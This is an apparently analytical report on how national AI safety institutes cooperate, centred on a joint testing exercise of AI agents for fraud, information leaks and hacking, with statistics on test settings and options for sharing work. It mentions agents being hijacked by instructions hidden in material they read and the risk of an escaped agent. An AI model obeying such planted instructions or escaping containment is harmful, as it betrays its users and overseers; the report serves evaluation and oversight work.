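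Three institutes also published their own answers to the open questions, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Canada's institute argued that testers should disclose a test's aims and methods but withhold cyber datasets and jailbreak details. France's institute advised testers with small budgets to ask first which decision the result will inform and what result would change it. Singapore's institute discussed how to test a whole product, not only the model inside it. The network plans to focus next on agents, which matter most for hacking.

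### What happened when institutes tested agents together?

The members held their first joint testing exercise in San Francisco in November 2024, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The second, in Paris in February 2025, tested how models handled conversations in several languages.

The third exercise, whose first results came out in July 2025, tested AI agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it in full. Every member except the United States took part. Singapore's institute led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and UK AISI led one on hacking. The participants mainly wanted to improve their methods, so they didn't name the models. That avoided a ranking, but outsiders cannot repeat the tests exactly as a result.

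In the fraud and leaks strand, two agents each attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. On average, one behaved safely in 46 per cent of cases and the other in 23 per cent. Two other language models graded the results, as did people fluent in each language. The better automatic grader disagreed with the people in 15 to 36 per cent of cases, depending on the language, and the automatic graders were usually too lenient.

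The human graders also noticed things that the scores didn't show. The agents seemed harder to hijack in Farsi than in English through instructions hidden in material they read, but the Canadian team found that in Farsi they often failed to use the tools the attack required. The team expects the agents to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable in it.

For the hacking strand, UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran the tests, and Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped to analyse them. They tested two open-source models, E and F, on two public sets of hacking exercises, Cybench (40 professional-level tasks) and Intercode (79 easier ones). In the standard set-up, a model had ten attempts at each task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and could use Python and a command line. Its temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, was 0.7. Each institute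 then varied different settings.

| What the institutes changed | Values | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E did worse at high temperatures; Model F changed little |
| Attempts per task | Up to 10 | Little extra precision after 5 |
| Token limit | 2.5 million and 5 million | Almost no additional successes |
| Instructions | Two alternative versions | No significant effect |
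| Tools | No Python, or no command line | Slightly fewer successes, with far more tokens used |

The choice of tasks mattered more than any of these settings. In one comparison, Model E succeeded in 67.5 per cent of attempts on Intercode and 10.5 per cent on Cybench, while Model F succeeded in 56.5 and 8.2 per cent. Two institutes that used different task sets could therefore report very different scores for the same model, even if they agreed on everything else.

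### What did the hacking tests teach?

Two tests can use the same temperatures and still differ in other settings that affect the results. Models E and F ran at the same temperatures, but only Model F had limits that ruled out unlikely words, which probably explains why only Model E's scores fell. On Intercode, raising Model E's temperature from 0.55 to 1.15 more than doubled the number of different actions it tried and cut its average score by 39 per cent. The list of key findings at the end of the report swaps the two models, but the detailed results consistently show that Model E declined. The participants recommend a quick trial on a few tasks to find good settings for each model before the full test.

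The finding that five attempts are nearly as good as ten also needs care. Five attempts at each of Intercode's 79 tasks make 395 attempts, so the standard error from chance differences between attempts is at most

√(0.25 / 395) ≈ 2.5 percentage points

Ten attempts per task would reduce the standard error to about 1.8 points. With five runs on a single cyber range, however, it could be as high as 22 points. A common rule of five attempts would therefore suit a large set of tasks but be nearly useless for a single range.

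In ten attempts at each Intercode task, Model E had both successes and failures on 49 per cent of the tasks, and Model F on 57 per cent. An institute that counts a task as solved after one success will report a much higher score than one that averages all the attempts. Institutes that use a common test therefore have to agree on which rule applies.

The results on token limits went out of date fastest. On Cybench, doubling the limit produced almost no more successes, even though Model E had run out of tokens in about 81 per cent of its failed attempts. Extra tokens had mostly stopped helping before one million. But UK AISI's later study with Irregular found that newer models continued to solve more tasks as their budgets rose to 50 million tokens. Seah and colleagues had anticipated this, and advised testers to check where extra tokens stop helping and set the limit beyond that point, rather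 than adopt a fixed number.

The transcripts, which record each step the models took, showed why more tokens hadn't helped. In 55 per cent of its attempts, Model E at some point repeated almost the same reasoning from one step to the next. Model F rarely did this, but it gave up in about 40 per cent of its failed attempts. Their Cybench scores were similarly low for nearly opposite reasons. A tester might improve Model E by giving it a way out of loops and Model F by telling it to keep trying, but would not learn this from the scores alone.

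The transcripts also revealed faulty tasks. The instructions for one Intercode task misnamed the file "encrypt.py" as "encrypt.txt", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another task required a file from the internet that the test computer couldn't reach, and both models failed all ten attempts. A search for error messages found signs of similar problems in 40 per cent of Model F's failed attempts and 13 per cent of Model E's.

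Despite such problems, the scores may not have been badly wrong, since the participants believed that better models could have found another way to solve the tasks. An automatic scan found failed internet connections in almost all of the roughly 40 hard tasks but in few easy ones. The missing connection may have made those tasks hard, or the agents may have searched the internet only when they were already stuck. Either way, institutes that all used the same faulty tasks could agree on a misleading score.

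The exercise does not show how closely two institutes' scores would match on the same test, because each institute varied different settings and the report gives results by model and setting rather than by institute.

### Is it easier with two countries?

Britain and the United States have gone furthest towards common tests. In August 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) reported that the American institute planned to work with the British one when giving safety feedback to the two companies. This spares developers contradictory advice. The institutes later ran joint tests, including one of Kimi K3, and published that one before the planned release of the model's weights, which a group of ten countries would probably not have managed.

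Britain's agreement with Australia, signed in Canberra on 25 May 2026, is at a much earlier stage. The two institutes will share information on what frontier models can do, including in cyberattacks and cyber defence, and work on best practice for testing. DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* adds that the agreement could lead to staff exchanges. A new institute could learn things from these that a written procedure leaves out. The Australian institute was still being set up at the time, according to the Australian Government (2026), so the agreement was more a plan to build capacity than a division of existing work.

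On 13 October 2026, Britain and Canada renewed a 2024 partnership. They promised regular exchanges on testing methods and will explore "coordinated evaluations", according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). The fuller text in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* also mentions compatible standards "to enable recognition" of good security practices. This could lead the two countries to accept each other's test results, but they have not promised to do so.

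Britain seems to want more such partners. After UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said that many countries wanted to learn from the institute. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that she named France, Germany and Canada as partners. She denied that this would weaken Britain's relationship with the United States.

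### What would a common test save?

Suppose five institutes each want four days with an unreleased model. If they test one after another, the developer has to wait 20 days. If they test at the same time, it has to supply five times as many copies of the model and answer five sets of questions about tools and settings. One institute might also want the safeguards off to measure what the model can do, while another wants them on to measure the risk to the public. A common test could include both conditions and let the developer prepare once.

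Sharing cyber ranges would save the institutes even more. If a range cost $1 million, an invented figure, five institutes could build one each, share them, and have the use of all five for $1 million apiece. Canada's institute has roughly US$7 million a year for all its work, so it could not easily build five by itself. Results from five ranges would also depend less on the peculiarities of any one.

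The institutes would still need to repeat some tests. UK AISI's own review missed the router error on Zero Energy, and a second team with a copy of the network might have found it.

### What stands in the way?

Sharing cyber ranges is difficult because each copy increases the risk that the design will leak and end up in a model's training data. Some tests also contain knowledge that governments share only with close allies. Britain and Canada plan to share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. Only four of the International Network's ten members belong to the Five Eyes, so the other six would have to accept conclusions without seeing all the evidence or wait for less sensitive versions.

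Access to unreleased models is even more uneven, and it can change suddenly. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* cites a September 2026 Bloomberg report that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until US authorities considered them secure. Rozen's *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* describes this as a request rather than an order. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI as a result.

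Anthropic had also suspended some outside cyber tests after the summer's incidents. Bloomberg reported that the company did not tell the institute why it withheld the model, so it is hard to know how much each reason mattered.

The administration reversed its position in October, after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Within about a month, UK AISI was testing a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. But Narayan warned that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Smaller members of the network can hardly count on access if Britain, which has the best-funded institute, can lose it this way.

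Different mandates can make cooperation harder, because a developer may be less open with UK AISI if the results go straight to the EU AI Office, which can fine the developer. The two institutions could solve this by agreeing in advance which results they will share, although the AI Office would then learn less from the partnership than it might want.

The evidence that the United States is withdrawing from joint work is mixed. The American centre founded the network, but it was missing from the third exercise, and Britain has since become coordinator. But the centre hosted the San Diego meeting several months after that exercise and tested Kimi K3 with UK AISI in July 2026. NIST said in February that the centre would continue to take part and to "advocate for U.S. interests". The United States seems to have become more selective rather than withdrawn, which still matters a great deal because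 most of the leading closed models are American.

China is not a member of the network. Other countries can test its open-weight models, but they cannot expect early access, advice from the developers or access to closed Chinese models. Chinese laboratories have no part in writing the network's methods, so they have less reason to use them. In September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. The two countries would need to agree on what counts as an incident for the channel to work well, although it does not involve joint testing.

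Britain may have another chance to involve China when it holds the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the country to be an "honest broker" for "a single set of global principles and standards" on frontier AI, and has said that this will be the main focus of the presidency. The G20 includes China and every member of the network except Kenya and Singapore. Heads of government could agree that developers should allow independent testing before release, though they will not settle details such as token budgets. Even that broad agreement is uncertain because President Trump opposes restraints on AI.

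Others would give the work to a wider or more powerful body. Rebecca Finlay, head of the non-profit Partnership on AI, proposes linking the institutes with the UN's Scientific Panel on AI, which all 193 member states set up (Finlay, 2026, *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*). This would give countries outside the network a say in what the institutes measure, but it would not solve the problem of access.

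In October 2026, around 400 scientists called for an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). They want developers to keep frontier models separate from outside networks at first. Countries might agree more easily on containment than on capability tests, because an escaped agent can harm people in any country and containment rules do not require anyone to reveal what a model can do.

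### How could countries divide the work?

The least demanding arrangement is for institutes to share methods but run their own tests and draw their own conclusions. This can probably work even when politics gets in the way, since participants in the third exercise ran Cybench with code from the US centre although the United States did not take part. Sharing methods also doesn't require any institute to reveal its secret tasks.

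But the temperature results show that written advice is not enough. The institutes would need to share exact settings and the software that applies them, and someone would have to correct faulty tasks for everyone. The institutes would still run many of the same tests, so developers would save little time.

Mutual recognition would save more work, because one institute would accept another's result instead of repeating the test, as many countries already do with laboratory tests of ordinary products. Canada's institute, for example, might accept a British score as evidence and use its own staff for something else. The AI Office could also take the score into account, but it would still have to reach its own legal conclusion.

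The exercises do not yet support this arrangement. They haven't shown that two institutes get similar results on the same test, and the third one uncovered several faults that a final score would have hidden. The institutes would need to exchange full transcripts and repeat part of each test. Suppose Canada repeated one attempt at each of Intercode's 79 tasks to check a British result based on ten attempts per task. At a success rate of about 50 per cent, the uncertainty in the difference between the two scores would be at most about

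1.96 × √(0.25/790 + 0.25/79) ≈ 0.12

or 12 percentage points. A larger gap would suggest that something other than luck was involved. This check would cost a tenth as much as repeating the whole test, but it would miss smaller errors and any fault in the tasks themselves.

Recognition is therefore most realistic for narrow tasks with a checkable answer, between institutes that already trust each other. It would be premature for tests graded by a language model, because the models' grades in the third exercise often differed from human grades. Cyber ranges fall in between, because their goals are easy to check but each institute has very few ranges.

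Institutes could also test together and specialise. The third exercise partly worked this way. Singapore ran the fraud and leaks tests for everyone, and each country's experts graded results in languages they knew. This arrangement has the best evidence behind it. Even with its larger budget, UK AISI could not easily have replaced the Farsi speakers who understood why the agents seemed safer, and Kenya contributed fraud tasks that the existing datasets lacked.

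Joint work with many partners is slow, however. The full report came out about six months after the first results, and by then developers had released better models. An institute with four days to test an unreleased model cannot wait for eight others to comment. Realistically, two or three institutes could test a new model quickly, while the larger group builds tasks in advance and studies the transcripts afterwards.

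Specialisation also makes every member dependent on the specialist. If UK AISI did all the network's hacking tests, a dispute between the British and American governments could leave every member without results for new American models. At least one other institute would need to maintain the skills and cyber ranges to do them too. The EU AI Office is a strong candidate because it helped run the hacking tests in the third exercise and can legally demand access to a model, although usually only after release.
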